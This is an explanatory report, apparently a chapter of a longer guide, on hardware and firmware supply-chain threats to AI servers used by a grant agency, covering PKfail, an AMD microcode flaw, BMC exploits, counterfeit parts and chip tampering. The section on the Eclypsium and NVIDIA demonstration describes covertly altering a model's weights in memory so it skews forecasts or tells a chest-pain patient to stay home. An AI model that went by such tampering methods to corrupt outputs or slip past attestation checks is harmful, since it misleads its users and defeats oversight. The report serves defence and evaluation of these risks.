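In 2024 the security company Binarly reported a flaw it called PKfail. Hundreds of computer models, from makers including Dell, Intel and Supermicro, had shipped with a test platform key from the firmware supplier AMI. The key's certificate was labelled "DO NOT TRUST", and AMI expected manufacturers to replace the key, but many hadn't. Someone had also put one of the private keys on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password.

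With that key, an attacker who has administrator access to an affected server can add their own signer, and secure boot will accept their boot loader. Measured boot can detect this if the change comes after the agency has fixed its baseline, because the new signer changes PCR 7 and the new boot loader changes PCR 4.

If the server arrived with the extra signer already installed, the agency might record both values as normal, so it should check the certificates in the event log before approving the values. A test key is easy to recognise by name, so the agency can find it before anyone has exploited it. PKfail matters less for a confidential VM, which starts from its own virtual firmware.

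*Microcode* is the code inside a processor that controls how it carries out some of its instructions. AMD signs each microcode update, and the processor is supposed to refuse any update AMD hasn't signed. In February 2025 AMD disclosed CVE-2024-56161, a flaw in that check which Google researchers had found. The processor computed its hashes with a method that is secure only while its key is secret, and AMD had used an example key printed in a NIST document.

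Anyone who recognised the key could forge data that produced the hash the processor expected. The toy function in the measured-boot example had the same weakness. The researchers demonstrated the flaw with an update that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. AMD warned that malicious microcode could compromise both the secrecy and the integrity of a confidential VM.

Microcode updates disappear when the power goes off, so someone who wanted to plant one before delivery would have to hide it in the motherboard firmware, which loads microcode at every start. AMD has fixed the check, and its certificates record the microcode version, so a verifier set to require the right minimum version will reject a processor that lacks the fix. Before February 2025, though, few customers would have had reason to set that minimum.

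### The computer that manages the server

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a *baseboard management controller* (BMC), which lets administrators control the machine remotely. According to NVIDIA, a BMC can change firmware settings, install firmware updates and control how the server starts, in some cases while the server is off. It runs independently of the operating system, and security monitoring often doesn't cover it. NVIDIA's DGX H100 servers use one. NVIDIA's security team examined BMC firmware, found 18 flaws and built nine working exploits.

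There have been other serious cases:

- Eclypsium's *Securing supply chains for GenAI models and hardware* describes a flaw in NVIDIA's DGX A100 servers, rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, that let an attacker run code without logging in.
- Ars Technica's *Supermicro server motherboards can be infected with unremovable malware* reports two flaws that Binarly found in Supermicro's BMCs in 2025. Binarly had gone back to look after Supermicro fixed an earlier flaw, and found worse ones.
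- In an earlier campaign that Ars Technica mentions, attackers infected HP devices through a flaw that HP had fixed four years before. The owners hadn't installed the fix.

For a rented server, the most relevant case is Cloudborne, which the hardware and firmware security company Eclypsium reported in 2019. An attacker could leave malicious BMC firmware on a machine, and the firmware would still be there for the next customer even after the hosting company reinstalled the operating system. The grant agency could therefore receive a server that a previous customer had tampered with, even if everyone at the hosting company was honest.

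Ordinary measured boot may not reveal altered BMC firmware, because it mainly records what the main processor loads, and the BMC runs its own firmware. A confidential VM protects its memory from the BMC. But a BMC that can replace the motherboard's firmware would give an attacker the access that Fabricked and Mior start from, so the minimum versions the verifier accepts matter here too. The agency should ask the hosting company whether it reinstalls BMC firmware between customers, and whether any component outside the BMC checks that firmware.

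### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

In October 2026 Eclypsium published an attack on an AI model that it had developed with NVIDIA. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as a way to affect a model's reasoning while evading traditional security tools. The researchers remotely altered a model's weights in memory, which raised the probability it gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In a second test, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home.

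The model's files did not change. Eclypsium's report, quoted in *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (International Business Times, 2026), calls this an "integrity gap" between what the server loaded and what is producing the answers. The report covers adapters and system prompts as well as weights. *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) cites the report's example of a model that writes software and starts choosing unsafe components. *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news story, puts the time needed at under a minute.

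The attack has demanding conditions. According to *AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026), a Turkish account of CNN's coverage, the attacker needs access to the BMC or to a *data processing unit* (DPU), a networking card with its own processor, and some security settings must be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and change the machine's memory. NVIDIA replied that strong memory-access protection blocks this route.

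NVIDIA's reply is reasonable but incomplete. In the grant example, a confidential VM would treat the DPU as an untrusted plug-in device, and the GPU's firewall should keep the DPU away from the weights. But a server with only measured boot would keep passing its checks while an attacker changed the scores. The demonstration is therefore a good reason to turn those protections on and have a verifier confirm that they are on, though it isn't evidence that they fail.

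Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that checks the hardware and firmware of AI servers, and in December 2025 it joined NVIDIA's programme for start-ups (Eclypsium (2025)). NVIDIA sells the protections that it recommends. However, two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and considered them credible. The commercial interest is a better reason to doubt the problem's urgency than to doubt that the attack works.

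### Swapped parts and added ones

Many people handle a server before it reaches a rack. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that counterfeit chips are entering global distribution channels. Most counterfeiters presumably want money rather than influence over research grants, but a fake part may lack the protections of the real one.

Deliberate interception has happened too. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked describe NSA staff opening shipments of network equipment, installing implants and sending the boxes on. Bloomberg's 2018 story about spy chips on Supermicro motherboards is much weaker evidence, because Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied it and Bloomberg produced no sample.

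A *component certificate* is a list of a server's main parts and their serial numbers, which the maker signs and ties to the server's TPM. When the server arrives, the customer can use software to read the identities of the installed parts and compare them with the list. This catches a swapped network card or a missing memory module, but a counterfeit part can pass the check by reporting the genuine part's serial number.

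*Device-to-device attestation* is harder to defeat because one component requests a fresh report from another, which must sign it with a key that its manufacturer installed. A counterfeit without a genuine key can't produce a valid signature. The usual standard is SPDM, which NVIDIA's driver uses with the GPU. The agency could require this attestation for every device that can access the server's memory, though older or cheaper parts may not support it.

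Neither method detects an implant that doesn't identify itself. A memory interposer, for example, relays signals but has no serial number or key, so the parts list still matches and every device still responds correctly. Finding one requires a physical inspection, ideally before the server is sealed and first put into service.

### Malicious chips and the companies that make them

A hidden circuit inside the processor is even harder to find. Someone at the design company could add one, or someone at the factory could alter the design before manufacture.

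Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, tested whether inspection can find changes made at the factory. They photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which colleagues had made 40 small changes. The researchers found 37 of them. This is encouraging, but the inspection destroys the chip, so the result is only evidence about other chips from the same production run. The inspector also needs the design files, which AMD, Intel and NVIDIA don't give to customers. The chips in the study had much larger features than a modern server processor. If the malicious circuit is in the original design, the chip will match the files and the inspection will miss it.

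The agency therefore has to trust the chip maker, and no lower layer checks the maker. Trust in other parties can be reduced. Tinfoil's customers, for example, don't have to trust the servers that deliver its certificates and signed releases, because their software checks everything those servers send. But those checks rely on Sigstore's root of trust and a copy of AMD's root certificate built into the software. If AMD's root key signed a false certificate, the software would accept a false server.

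This makes the maker a single point of failure for every machine it has sold. Anyone who stole its root key, a dishonest employee with access to it, or a government that could compel its use could vouch for any software on any of those machines. Open designs would help somewhat. Caliptra, a root of trust that AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA developed together, has a published design that outsiders can review, though they can't see whether the factory built it as published.

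Chip tampering is probably the least worrying of the grant agency's risks before delivery. A chip maker would risk its whole business to change a grant score, and a government with such a capability would be unlikely to waste it on one. An agency that handled weapons research might judge the risk differently. The library that nobody has reviewed, the model of uncertain origin and the BMC with four-year-old firmware are more likely problems, and the agency can do something about all three.

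| Attack point | Defence | What the agency still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Public source code | Review; fewer libraries; a delay before adopting new releases | The maintainers and reviewers |
| Release archive | Builds from both the archive and the repository | The repository's contents |
| Build server | A rebuild on an independent machine | The source and the compiler |
| Published model weights | Rewording tests; comparison with another publisher's model | The publisher and its training data |
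| Fine-tuning data | A record of who added each example; reading a sample | The agency's own staff |
| Secure boot keys | Inspection of the certificates before approval | The companies that hold the private keys |
| Microcode | Minimum versions in the verifier | The processor's own signature check |
| Management controller | Updates; fresh firmware for each customer; a confidential VM and GPU | The hosting company and the controller's maker |
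| Boards and plug-in parts | Component certificates; device attestation; inspection and seals | The part makers' keys and the inspector |
| Chip design and manufacture | Imaging of sample chips; processors from two makers | The design, the factory and the untested chips |
| The chip maker's root key | Agreement between servers from two makers | At least one of the two makers |
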